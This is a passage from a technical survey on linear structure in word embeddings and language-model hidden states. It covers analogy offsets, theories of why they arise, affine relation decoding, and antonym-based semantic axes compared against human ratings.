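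The missing information may still be in the vectors in another form. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, averaged the offset over many example pairs, which cancels some of the peculiarities of individual words. This raised the accuracy of skip-gram vectors on inflections from 61 to 70 percent. They also tried a method without offsets, which trains a classifier to recognize the target class, such as capitals, and looks for a word that is both likely to belong to that class and close to c. Accuracy rose to 87 percent on inflections and from 11 to 46 percent on word formation, but only from 9 to 15 percent on relations such as synonyms. Rogers and colleagues found that this method works just as well when input words are allowed as answers. Because the classifier is linear, its success supports the idea that a class of words can be identified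 by a direction in the vector space, even where word pairs don't form parallelograms.

### Analogies in language models

Fournier and colleagues tested the static vectors in the input table of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, in the same way as word2vec. GPT-2's vectors did better than word2vec on word formation, scoring 36 percent on the standard test, but worse on inflections, scoring 12 percent. On world knowledge, their pairing consistency was 0.51, which is close to chance. Common capitals may be an exception. The forum post *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* reports that the average offset between countries and capitals in one model's input table explained 18.6 percent of the variance for countries left out of the average, compared with 0.25 percent for a random vector.

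Hidden states are a harder case, because they contain a lot of information besides a word's meaning. The hidden state for "boat" may also encode that the word starts with "b", is in lower case and rhymes with "coat". Subtracting one hidden state from another mixes differences in meaning with these other differences. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tried to separate the two in Llama-2-7b, Meta's 2023 language model. They gave the model each place name after the words "She travelled to" and took the hidden state at the name's last token. With these raw states, the result was closest to the right answer, such as Beijing for Athens − Greece + China, in 47 percent of cases at best.

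They then used parts of the model itself as a filter. The attention step in each layer consists of many heads that work in parallel, and two matrices determine what each head can carry from one position to another. The matrix V compresses a hidden state into far fewer dimensions, and the matrix O turns the result back into a vector of the original size. The product OV therefore keeps what the head normally copies and removes the rest. In earlier work, Feucht and other researchers had found "concept induction heads", which copy the meanings of words, and "token induction heads", which copy the exact tokens. For the new experiment they added up the matrices of the top 80 concept heads,

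L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀,

and multiplied every hidden state by L before doing the arithmetic.

Accuracy on capitals rose to 80 percent, about as high as when the model answers the same questions with five examples in its prompt. The corresponding matrix for the token heads, which keeps information about spelling, raised accuracy on word forms (such as using "code" and "coding" to get from "dance" to "dancing") from about 30 to about 80 percent. Adding up the matrices of all the model's heads gave worse results on most tasks, so the choice of heads matters. Plural nouns worked with both filters, because "cows" differs from "cow" in both meaning and spelling. Plural verbs worked only with the token filter, probably because the "-es" in "searches" marks grammatical agreement and hardly changes the meaning.

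Feucht and colleagues could also reduce the filter L from 4,096 dimensions to 256 without lowering the accuracy. The regular offsets therefore occupy a small part of the hidden state, and the other dimensions obscure them when whole hidden states are compared.

These scores are not directly comparable with those of word2vec. The program had to choose only among the words of the same task, which is much easier than searching a whole vocabulary. On the other hand, it could also choose the input words, and many of its remaining errors were input words. It failed some tasks altogether, including opposites, which can't work as parallelograms. If the same offset v leads from "possible" to "impossible" and back, then v must equal −v, which is true only of the zero vector. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths compared word vectors with human judgments in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017),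 and also concluded that some of the method's limits come from geometry and not from poor training.

### Does the model do this arithmetic itself?

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found evidence that language models perform similar additions without researchers computing the sums. In GPT-2 Medium, some of the later feed-forward networks produce a vector that works like the instruction "get the capital". Adding it to the hidden state for "Poland" makes the model output "Warsaw". The researchers found such additions for capital cities, past tenses and capitalization, in models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters.

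This is stronger evidence than a score on an analogy test, because the added vector changes the output. But this kind of success is less demanding, because the sum doesn't have to match any particular vector for "Warsaw". The rest of the model only has to turn the sum into a state that gives "Warsaw" the highest score. Feucht and colleagues suspect that the "get the capital" vector is the same as the offset Athens − Greece after their filter, but the two vectors come from different models.

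*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) examined six language models on tasks such as antonyms and capitals. It found a few directions along which the words in the questions and the words in the answers form separate clusters, and took this as support for the idea that models use vector algebra. But the shuffled pairs of Fournier and colleagues also had separate clusters. Such clusters show that a model distinguishes countries from capitals, without showing whether a common offset leads from each country to its own capital.

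Even within a single model, the answer depends on the relation. Lee and colleagues describe a study of two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. Both had a linear representation of the relation between countries and their capitals, whose names often occur together in text. The researchers found no such representation for companies and their chief executives, whose names occur together less often.

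## Why do the differences between word vectors line up?

Where the differences between word vectors are parallel, the cause must lie in the statistics of the text and in how training compresses them, because nobody trained word2vec or GloVe to produce this pattern. Most explanations begin with a regularity that Pennington and colleagues pointed out when they introduced GloVe.

### From equal ratios to equal offsets

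The word "he" appears more often near "king" than near "queen", and more often near "man" than near "woman". For "dress" it is the other way round, and for "food" gender makes hardly any difference. The ratio condition states this as a formula. For every context word x,

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ≈ p(x | man) / p(x | woman),

where p(x | king) is the probability that a word near "king" is x.

Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, shows how equal offsets follow from ratios of word probabilities. The vector for a word w is its whole row of the PMI table, which contains log p(x | w) − log p(x) for each context word x. Subtracting the row for "queen" from the row for "king" cancels log p(x) and leaves log [p(x | king) / p(x | queen)]. If "he" is four times as likely near "king" as near "queen", and also four times as likely near "man" as near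 "woman", then the king − queen and man − woman offsets both have log 4 ≈ 1.39 in the column for "he". If the ratios match in every column, the two offsets are equal.

The argument also applies to short vectors that reproduce the PMI table exactly. The vector king − queen − man + woman then has a dot product of zero with every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, it must be the zero vector.

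Real vectors do not reproduce the table exactly. In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) trained vectors whose dot products differed from the PMI values by 17 percent on average. Comparing candidate answers to an analogy involves six such dot products, and the best and second-best answers usually differ by less than the error. Errors this large could easily have hidden the parallelograms, but the parallelograms still appear. The derivation also assumes the ratio condition, which is the condition that most needs explaining.

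### Random walks, distances and paraphrases

Arora and colleagues addressed the errors. They modeled a text as generated by a topic, represented by a vector c that drifts slowly at random. At each moment, the probability of writing the word w is proportional to e raised to the power c · w. Words whose vectors point in similar directions therefore tend to appear close together. If the word vectors are also spread evenly in all directions, the PMI of two words is approximately their dot product divided by the number of dimensions, even when the vectors have few dimensions.

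Each context word then gives one noisy equation for the offset king − queen. The vocabulary had 68,430 words, so 300-dimensional vectors would give 68,430 equations in only 300 unknowns. Most of the noise averages out, as it does when fitting a straight line to thousands of points. The relative error shrinks by a factor of about 15, the square root of 68,430/300. On this account, compression helps with analogies as well as saving space.

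The theory's weak point is its assumption that word vectors are spread evenly. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) cites measurements showing that skip-gram vectors are not spread evenly. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022) adds that the theory predicts a link between a vector's length and the word's frequency that skip-gram and GloVe vectors don't show.

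Ethayarajh and colleagues did without the random walk and asked which word pairs can form a parallelogram. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so "king" must be as far from "queen" as "man" is from "woman". The squared distance between two vectors depends on their dot product with each other and on the dot product of each with itself. If the vectors reproduce the table, these are PMI values, including the PMI of a word with itself. Assuming that every word has the same chance of appearing near another copy of itself, the distance depends only on

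csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y),

and the higher this number, the closer the two words. A parallelogram therefore requires the same csPMI for king–queen as for man–woman, and the same for king–man as for queen–woman.

This condition is easy to check against a text, but it assumes that the vectors reproduce the table exactly and that word and context vectors have the same arrangement. In trained vectors, the correlation between csPMI and distance was only moderate, with an absolute value a little above 0.5. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, object that equal opposite sides do not guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. The theorem also requires the four words to lie in one plane, which excludes most other shapes but still allows a bow tie, in which two sides cross.

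Allen and Hospedales proposed an account based on paraphrase. Consider the places where "man" and "queen" both appear, and those where "king" and "woman" both appear. If the surrounding words have the same distribution in both, the two pairs paraphrase each other. For vectors made of PMI values, the following is always true:

queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error.

The paraphrase error's entry for a context word x is log [p(x | queen, man) / p(x | king, woman)]. The dependence error arises because "king" and "woman" do not occur independently. It cancels if "queen" and "man" depend on each other in the same way.

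Since this is an identity, it needs no assumption about how word vectors are distributed or how often words occur. The account does require compression to preserve sums approximately, which Allen and Hospedales assume for word2vec without proving it. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that the account lacks systematic evidence that the errors are small in practice. It also doesn't explain why a language contains such paraphrases.

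### Words as lists of attributes

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues propose an explanation that treats a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, male or female, and plural or singular. Their main assumption is that each attribute independently affects which other words tend to appear near the word.

In the simplest version, both values of every attribute are equally common. If two words share the value of attribute k, they occur together 1 + sₖ times as often as they otherwise would, and if they differ in it, 1 − sₖ times as often. The number sₖ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the attribute matters. The effects of the attributes multiply, so

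P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) = (1 ± s₁)(1 ± s₂) … (1 ± s_d),

with a plus sign for each attribute the words a and b share. The ratio condition now follows from the model. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so all other factors cancel, and the ratio p(x | king) / p(x | queen) depends only on the gender of x. The same is true of "man" and "woman".

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, with one term per attribute. Write aₖ and bₖ for the two words' values of attribute k, each either +1 or −1. Each term has only two possible values, so it can take the form of a constant plus gₖaₖbₖ, where

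gₖ = ½ log [(1 + sₖ) / (1 − sₖ)].

Adding up the constants gives a single number δ, and

PMI(a, b) = δ + g₁a₁b₁ + g₂a₂b₂ + … + g_d a_d b_d.

Apart from δ, this is the dot product of two vectors, (√g₁ a₁, …, √g_d a_d) for the first word and (√g₁ b₁, …, √g_d b_d) for the second. The eigenvector formula for word vectors gives the same vectors, because in this model each attribute is an eigenvector of the PMI table. The constant δ is the same for all pairs of words, so it doesn't affect offsets. Changing attribute k from −1 to +1 adds 2√gₖ to coordinate k of any word's vector and leaves the other coordinates unchanged.

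If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, the formula gains terms that depend on only one of the two words. The vectors are then affine in the attributes, meaning each is a fixed vector plus a fixed contribution from every attribute, so the offsets are still equal.

### King, man, woman and queen

Suppose there are only two attributes, royal with strength g₁ = 0.9 and male with strength g₂ = 0.4. These strengths correspond to s₁ = 0.72 and s₂ = 0.38. Two words that agree on royalty therefore occur together about six times as often as two that disagree (1.72 against 0.28), while agreeing on gender only roughly doubles the rate. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.4 are 0.95 and 0.63, which gives the vectors:

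| Word | Royal | Male | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | +1 | +1 | (0.95, 0.63) |
| man | −1 | +1 | (−0.95, 0.63) |
| woman | −1 | −1 | (−0.95, −0.63) |
| queen | +1 | −1 | (0.95, −0.63) |

The first coordinate of king − man + woman is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.95 = 0.95, and the second is 0.63 − 0.63 − 0.63 = −0.63. This is exactly the vector for "queen". With only one dimension, the vectors would encode only the stronger attribute, royalty, so "king" and "queen" would have the same vector.

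The alignment depends on taking logarithms. The table of raw ratios has an additional eigenvector for the product of the two attributes, which adds a coordinate of +0.52 for "king" and "woman" and −0.52 for "man" and "queen". In that coordinate, king − man + woman is 1.57, far from the −0.52 of "queen". With all of the raw table's eigenvectors included, the sum is closer to "king" than to "queen".

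Korchinski and colleagues checked this on Wikipedia, with vectors for 10,000 words and the Google analogy questions. Vectors built from the logarithms were more accurate than those built from the raw ratios, and their accuracy leveled off as the number of dimensions grew, as the model predicts. The eigenvalues of the PMI table also varied widely. This is evidence against the even spread in Arora and colleagues' theory, which would make all the eigenvalues equal.

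Real languages lack words for most combinations of attributes, so Korchinski and colleagues also simulated a language with gaps. They kept a random 15 percent of the 4,096 words that twelve attributes allow, added noise to the co-occurrence counts, and found that analogies still worked very well.

### Removing the pairs themselves

The offset from "king" to "queen" does not seem to come mainly from sentences that mention both words. Korchinski and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed such pairs from the training text and found that the analogies still held. They got a similar result themselves when they erased each pair's co-occurrences from the Wikipedia table, which reduced accuracy only slightly.

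Their model explains why. With eight attributes there are 256 words and 65,536 cells in the table. Each word has exactly one partner that differs from it only in gender, so erasing all these pairs changes 256 cells, or 0.4 percent. The gender eigenvector depends on the whole table, including how often "king" occurs with every other male word and every other female word. As the number of attributes grows, the eigenvalues grow much faster than the disturbance from the erased cells. For a similar reason, the months of the year kept their circular order when Karkada and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences between them.

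### From word pairs to next-word prediction

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) extended the idea of binary attributes to next-token prediction. In their model, each possible next token has a value for every concept, and the text so far determines the values of some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open.

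The final hidden state λ(x) and the unembedding vectors γ(y) determine the odds of "king" to "queen":

log [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(king) − γ(queen)).

Suppose that whenever the text leaves gender open, the odds of male to female are the same, whatever else the text says. The left side is then the same number for king and queen as for man and woman. The two offsets therefore have equal dot products with the hidden states for all such texts, and can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of those hidden states. Jiang and colleagues prove this first result for odds that match exactly, as they would if the concepts were statistically independent, and acknowledge that this requirement is strict. In real text, the odds of "he" to "she" are different after a sentence about a plumber than after one about a nurse, even if neither sentence specifies the person's gender.

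Jiang and colleagues' second result concerns texts that settle the concept, and it does not need matching odds. After "She was crowned", the probability of "king" should be close to zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so training keeps increasing the difference between the scores of "queen" and "king". They isolated this part of the training for a single concept, with the hidden states held fixed, and proved that the offsets of all word pairs for that concept turn toward one shared direction, with their cosine similarity approaching 1. If training also adjusts the hidden states, and all the vectors start out equally long and at right angles to each other, the difference between the two hidden states ends up pointing the same way.

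Both results apply only to unembedding vectors and the final hidden state. The proofs assume that each text has its own hidden state, which training can adjust freely. They do not model transformer layers, so they do not explain directions in a model's middle layers.

In simulations with three to seven concepts that had random dependencies between them, the average cosine similarity between offsets for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00. Linear structure can therefore arise even when concepts are not independent. Jiang and colleagues compared LLaMA-2's hidden states for the same sentences in French and Spanish. The average difference aligned better with unembedding offsets for related concepts than for unrelated ones, though less closely than in the simulations.

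### When an offset is not enough

Inside a language model, the hidden state for "Miles Davis" can contain many facts, including that he played the trumpet and was born in Alton, Illinois. Adding a fixed offset would keep all of them, whereas a matrix can filter out everything but the instrument. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, therefore looked for a more general kind of linear relation,

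o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the hidden state of the subject (Miles Davis) in a middle layer and o is the final hidden state that produces the object (trumpet). This is an affine map, with a matrix W and a fixed vector b for each relation. The analogy offset is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged.

They calculated W from the model itself rather than training it to give the right answers. They worked out how small changes in s would change o, averaged the result over eight examples, and scaled it up because it tended to underestimate the changes. They then tested the map on other subjects, using only facts the model got right. The main tests used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

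For 48 percent of the 47 relations, the map gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. Adding only a fixed offset or applying the map to the subject's static vector, before the layers had added facts to it, did worse for every type of relation. Reversing the maps also gave a change to the hidden state of "Miles Davis" that would make the model answer "guitar".

The affine map worked less well for other relations, even though they seem similar. For example, the model could name the chief executives of some companies, but the map did not reproduce those answers well.

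For grammatical forms, the fixed vector b may be unnecessary. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that the matrix alone matched the model's answers in 90 percent of cases. A common offset is still possible, since a matrix can produce one from any component that all the subjects' hidden states share.

Part of the variation may come from the method. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes affine probes trained to map a subject's hidden state to the unembedding vector of the answer, then tested on subjects left out of training. Their score is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank among all tokens, so 1 means the answer always ranked first and 0.5 could mean it always ranked second. At the best layer, the score was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. However, a trained probe can find information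 that the model does not use, whereas Hernandez and colleagues approximated the model's own computation.

### How often the training text mentions both

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that a model's training text predicts which relations are linear. They computed affine maps for 25 factual relations in GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, a model whose training text is public. They then counted how often each subject and object occurred together in the training text, about 2 trillion tokens for OLMo. They measured linearity as the share of cases in which an edit calculated from the map changed the model's answer as intended.

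This share had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and object occurred together, and weaker correlations with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). On average, edits worked more than 90 percent of the time for relations above a threshold of co-occurrences per pair. The threshold was about 1,000 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Larger models may need fewer examples, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to tell.

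The stage of training mattered little. After 41 billion tokens, an early version of OLMo was already very likely to have a good linear map for a relation if its pairs had occurred together often enough. The link between frequency and linearity was also strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could use the quality of one model's maps to estimate roughly how often terms occurred in another model's training text. But this is a correlation, and they did not train models on text with altered frequencies. The models also recalled the frequent relations more accurately, so linearity could partly reflect how well a model has learned a relation.

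### What independence leaves out

This result differs from the experiments on word vectors, where the offset from "king" to "queen" survived without any co-occurrences of the two words. The kind of relation may explain the difference. Thousands of other words carry information about gender, so a model can learn the offset without seeing "king" and "queen" together. Few words other than the names themselves connect a company with its chief executive, so a model has to learn most of these connections one at a time. A list of independent attributes shared across the vocabulary therefore describes relations like gender much better than relations like the one between a company and its chief executive.

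Attributes can also have effects together that none has alone. For example, "queen" occurs near "bee" and "hive", which neither being royal nor being female explains. Any such effect reintroduces the product coordinate that made the analogy fail in the table of raw ratios. The sum's distance from "queen" depends on how large these effects are compared with those of the separate attributes.

Korchinski and colleagues name two more limitations: words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies. They showed that adding a neutral third value, for words to which an attribute doesn't apply, leaves the main structure intact. But they left hierarchies to later work, and Nava and Wyart have since studied them.

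## How can one direction order things from cold to hot?

The vectors for "hot" and "cold" are usually close together, even though the words have opposite meanings. Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages*, explain this with the sentences "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". Both words fit the same sentence, so a model that places words by their contexts puts them near each other.

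This makes opposites hard to tell from synonyms. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu, 2016) measured the cosine similarity between the skip-gram vectors of the two words in each of 2,100 English pairs, half of them synonyms and half opposites. A random pair of synonyms had a higher cosine similarity than a random pair of opposites only about 65 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

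But opposites do not share every context. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, "issue" occurs with both "formal" and "informal", while "conception" occurs only with "formal" and its synonyms, and "rumor" only with "informal" and its synonyms. Only contexts like "conception" and "rumor" can produce a scale from informal to formal, and subtracting one opposite's vector from the other's is a way to isolate them.

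### Subtracting what hot and cold share

In an invented three-dimensional space, let hot = (4, 1, 0) and cold = (4, −1, 0). The large first coordinate stands for everything the two words have in common, such as appearing in sentences about water and the weather. Their dot product is 16 − 1 = 15 and each has length √17, so their cosine similarity is 15/17, or about 0.88. But subtracting cold from hot cancels the shared coordinate and leaves the offset (0, 2, 0). Dividing this offset by its length gives the direction (0, 1, 0).

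If we add soup = (1, 0.6, 3) and snow = (1.5, −0.8, 2), their projections onto this direction are 0.6 and −0.8, which puts soup on the hot side and snow on the cold side. "Hot" scores 1 and "cold" scores −1.

The vector for "hot" alone would rank snow as hotter than soup, because its dot product is 5.2 with "snow" and 4.6 with "soup". Snow scores high because people often mention it when they talk about temperature, whether hot or cold. The dot products with "cold" are 3.4 for soup and 6.8 for snow. Subtracting these from the dot products with "hot" gives 4.6 − 3.4 = 1.2 for soup and 5.2 − 6.8 = −1.6 for snow, and dividing by the offset's length of 2 gives 0.6 and −0.8 again.

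In the simplified word2vec that Karkada and colleagues analyzed, the dot product of two word vectors is close to their PMI, so the difference between two dot products is roughly the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, as with "king" and "queen". If the invented vectors came from such a model, the 1.2 for soup would mean that "soup" is about 3.3 times as likely to occur near "hot" as near "cold", and the −1.6 for snow would mean that "snow" is about five times as likely to occur near "cold" as near "hot".

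Subtracting the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" also removes most of a component that almost all words share. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, points out that this component dominates each word's vector. Without the subtraction, words with more of it would score higher on "hot" for reasons unrelated to heat.

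### From one pair of words to an axis

A single pair of opposites is a fragile basis for a scale, because "hot" and "cold" also differ in ways that have nothing to do with temperature. Researchers therefore usually average over several pairs. If p₁ to pₙ are the vectors of words at the hot pole and q₁ to qₘ those of words at the cold pole, the semantic axis a is

a = the average of (pᵢ − qⱼ) over all n × m pairs,

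and the score of a word w is its projection onto the axis,

score(w) = (w · a) / |a|,

where |a| is the length of a. The axis is the same as the average of the hot words minus the average of the cold words.

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) ran the main test of this method in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*. Their temperature axis used "hot", "warm" and "tropical" at one pole and "cold", "cool" and "frigid" at the other, which gives nine offsets to average. They built 16 other axes in the same way, for features such as size, danger and wealth.

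The nine offsets for a feature pointed in rather different directions. On average, one offset had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the average of the other eight, which is an angle of nearly 60 degrees. Some of this similarity arises only because the offsets share words, as "hot − cold" and "hot − cool" share "hot". Offsets built from six word vectors of equal length, all equally similar to one another, would have a similarity of 0.43. But the average similarity between an offset and the axis of a different feature was only 0.10, so the offsets for one feature do have something of their own in common. Since an axis is an average of such different offsets, it makes sense to ask whether it matches what people think.

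### Comparing the axes with people

Grand and colleagues chose nine categories, most with 50 members. The categories were animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, cities, US states and first names. They paired each category only with features that suited it, since people may describe a sport as dangerous but not as large. For each pairing of category and feature, 25 people rated every member on a slider from 0 to 100, with the pole words at the two ends. The study used 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors trained on 42 billion tokens of web text.

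They started with 56 combinations and dropped four because the raters hardly agreed with one another. One of the four was cities by temperature. Over the remaining 52, the median correlation between the axis and the average rating was 0.47. The axis put the typical pair of items in the same order as the raters 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The results ranged from nearly perfect to useless:

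| Category and feature | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| First names by gender | 0.94 | 87% |
| Weather by danger | 0.79 | 80% |
| Animals by size | 0.67 | 74% |
| US states by temperature | 0.57 | 74% |
| Weather by temperature | 0.47 | 66% |
| Animals by weight | 0.07 | 51% |
| Cities by cost | −0.16 | 47% |

Temperature is therefore a fairly typical feature. The axis did better on states than on weather, but the margins of error are wide (0.32 to 0.79 for states and 0.18 to 0.68 for weather), so the difference could be due to chance. The weather list also included earthquakes and tides, which have no obvious place on a scale from cold to hot.

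Disagreement among the raters explains little of the shortfall, since correcting for it raised the median correlation only from 0.47 to 0.52. The poor result for animals by weight is odd, because heavy animals are mostly large and the size axis worked well on the same animals. The words used to define the weight axis may be the reason. They were "heavy", "fat" and "thick" at one end and "light", "skinny" and "thin" at the other, and several of these describe a body's shape more than its weight.

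Using only one pole hardly worked, as the example of soup and snow would suggest. The median correlation fell to 0.06. The preprint, *Semantic Projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), reported a median of 0.18 for the pole with more of the feature, such as "large", "big" and "huge", and zero for the pole with less.

A few obvious cases could have produced these successes. "Whale" probably occurs near "huge" and "mouse" near "tiny", and two such extremes can produce a high correlation even if everything between them is ordered randomly. Grand and colleagues therefore took the 32 combinations on which the axis clearly worked and removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings from each. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. Agreement among the raters also fell for the remaining items, and the two declines did not differ significantly. The axes therefore also contain information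 about the middle of the scale.

The type of vector made some difference. The median was 0.33 with word2vec and 0.42 with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT takes a word's context into account, but it did no better than GloVe here.

### The choice of pole words

In *SemAxis*, An, Kwak and Ahn (2018) automated the choice of opposites by taking antonyms from ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts. They then asked online workers to confirm that the words were opposites, which left 732 pairs, each defining an axis. They scored words by cosine similarity with the axis, which also divides by the length of the word's vector, so that long vectors do not get extreme scores just because they are long.

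They tested the method on the scale from negative to positive, for which large lists of rated words exist. With "good" and "bad" as the poles, a random positive word scored higher than a random negative word 92 percent of the time. With "happy" and "evil", the figure was only 67 percent. Both pairs contrast something positive with something negative, but "happy" describes a feeling and "evil" a moral quality, so their offset also includes that difference. Adding each word's ten nearest neighbors to its pole raised the average over 100 such pairs only from 78 to 81 percent, but it raised the worst case to over 71 percent.

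The most suitable pole words are sometimes unexpected. In *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity*, Neu, Dillon and Erk (2025) wanted an axis for how far a verb describes a deliberate action, as "play" does and "freeze" does not. They tried various words and kept those that helped to predict the verbs' grammar. The best set had "think", "you", "he", "she" and "causally" at one pole and "affected" at the other. "Deliberate" and "intentional" did not help. Such an axis can be useful, but its label is a judgment about what it measures, as is the label "cold to hot" for the eigenvector that separated ice and snow from fire and oven.

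### Fitting a direction to the ratings

One can also find a direction by asking people to rate some things by temperature and fitting the direction to their ratings, instead of choosing pole words. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, tried this with ratings collected by Grand and colleagues. The resulting directions put only 54 percent of pairs in the right order for words left out of the fitting.

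The vectors have 300 dimensions and a category has at most 50 members, so some direction almost always reproduces the members' ratings exactly. Erk and Apidianaki showed this by shuffling the ratings among the words, so that a butterfly might get the tiger's rating for danger. They still found a perfect fit every time. So finding a direction that orders 50 things correctly is no evidence that the vectors represent the quality. The antonym axes are better evidence because nobody fitted them to the ratings.

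Human ratings and antonyms work best together. When Erk and Apidianaki fitted a direction to the ratings but also required it to stay close to the antonym axis, with the pole words at the extremes, the share of pairs in the right order rose from 64 to 80 percent. For weather by temperature, it rose from 69 to 76 percent. These figures include comparisons between a new word and a word whose rating the method had already used. Neu and colleagues, using somewhat different GloVe vectors, also counted only pairs in which both words were new. The antonym axes ordered 63 percent of those pairs correctly and the fitted ones 70 percent, so the improvement was smaller for new words.

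### An order without degrees

Unlike a thermometer, a semantic axis has no units or zero point. Doubling the length of every word vector would double every score, and adding the same vector to every word would shift every score by the same amount, but neither change would affect the order. In the invented example, soup's score of 0.6 only places it between snow and "hot" itself. The score doesn't measure the differences in degrees, and a score of zero doesn't mean lukewarm.

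The tests with human raters do not establish a zero point or a unit, because a correlation ignores both, and Grand and colleagues had also converted each person's ratings to a common scale. When Erk and Apidianaki tried to predict the ratings themselves, the antonym axes had a typical squared error above 1,000, although most ratings lay between −2 and 2. The combined method reduced the error to 0.7, but predicting the average rating for every word would give an error of about 1. Even the best method therefore recovered the order of the words much better than their actual ratings.

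A semantic axis could also order days correctly and stars correctly, yet rank a hot day as hotter than a cool star. The air on a hot day is at about 35 °C, while the surface of a red dwarf, which astronomers call a cool star, is at roughly 3,000 °C. In both phrases the adjective means hot or cool for a thing of that kind, and word embeddings are learned from text that uses the adjectives this way. Grand and colleagues' results cannot rule out this error, because their raters compared states only with states and weather only with weather.

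A language model could adjust the temperature scale to fit the noun. In "hot star", it can do so only at "star" or later, because the hidden state at "hot" cannot depend on later words.

### Other meanings of hot

"Hot" can also mean spicy, stolen or popular. Its static vector combines all these uses, so an axis built from "hot" and "cold" may place chili sauce near the hot end whatever its temperature. Averaging several words for each pole reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If the hot pole averages "hot", "warm" and "tropical", the last two don't mean spicy or stolen, but "hot" still makes up a third of the average. The cold pole has a similar problem because "cool" can also mean fashionable.

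Erk and Apidianaki's animal test includes a likely case of this. The size axis placed the mammoth far too high, above the whale. They suggest this may be because "mammoth" is also an adjective meaning enormous. The same axis also ranked the ant as larger than the seal, an error without such a simple explanation.

Some qualities would not fit on a straight axis even if every word had only one meaning. The months of the year, for example, form a circle.

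### Opposites inside language models

Antonym axes also work on the static vectors of large language models. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) found that words' scores on axes such as kind–cruel correlate highly with human ratings, although the axes overlap considerably.

A model could use context to separate opposites from synonyms in its hidden states. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, looked for this distinction in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. They took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of five relations: synonyms, antonyms, pairs in which the second word is more general (dog and animal), pairs in which it is more specific (dog and beagle), and unrelated pairs. They put each pair into short sentences such as "The word A relates to B" and averaged the hidden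 states over all the tokens. They then trained a linear probe to identify the relation and tested it on words it had not seen in training. Random guessing among the five relations would be right 20 percent of the time.

| Model | Antonyms, average over layers | Antonyms, best layer | Synonyms, average over layers | Synonyms, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (6 layers) | 65% | 68% | 46% | 49% |
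| GPT-2 (12 layers) | 68% | 73% | 50% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 91% | 98% | 72% | 74% |

At the best layer, antonyms were the easiest relation to recognize in all three models, and synonyms were the hardest. Accuracy on both was lowest in Pythia, higher in GPT-2, and highest in Llama.

No layer stood out. For antonyms, the best layer was only 3 to 7 percentage points more accurate than the average layer, and its position was uncertain. The information may therefore be spread throughout the model. Diera and Scherp place most of it in the middle layers because the average layer position, weighted by accuracy, is near the middle of each model, but that average would also be in the middle if every layer were equally accurate.

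Cosine similarity showed almost none of this. In Pythia, synonyms and antonyms had modestly different similarities in the input table and no difference in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words all became about equally similar, though a slight difference returned in Llama's last layer. As with hot and cold in the invented example, words can have similar vectors overall and still differ along a particular direction.

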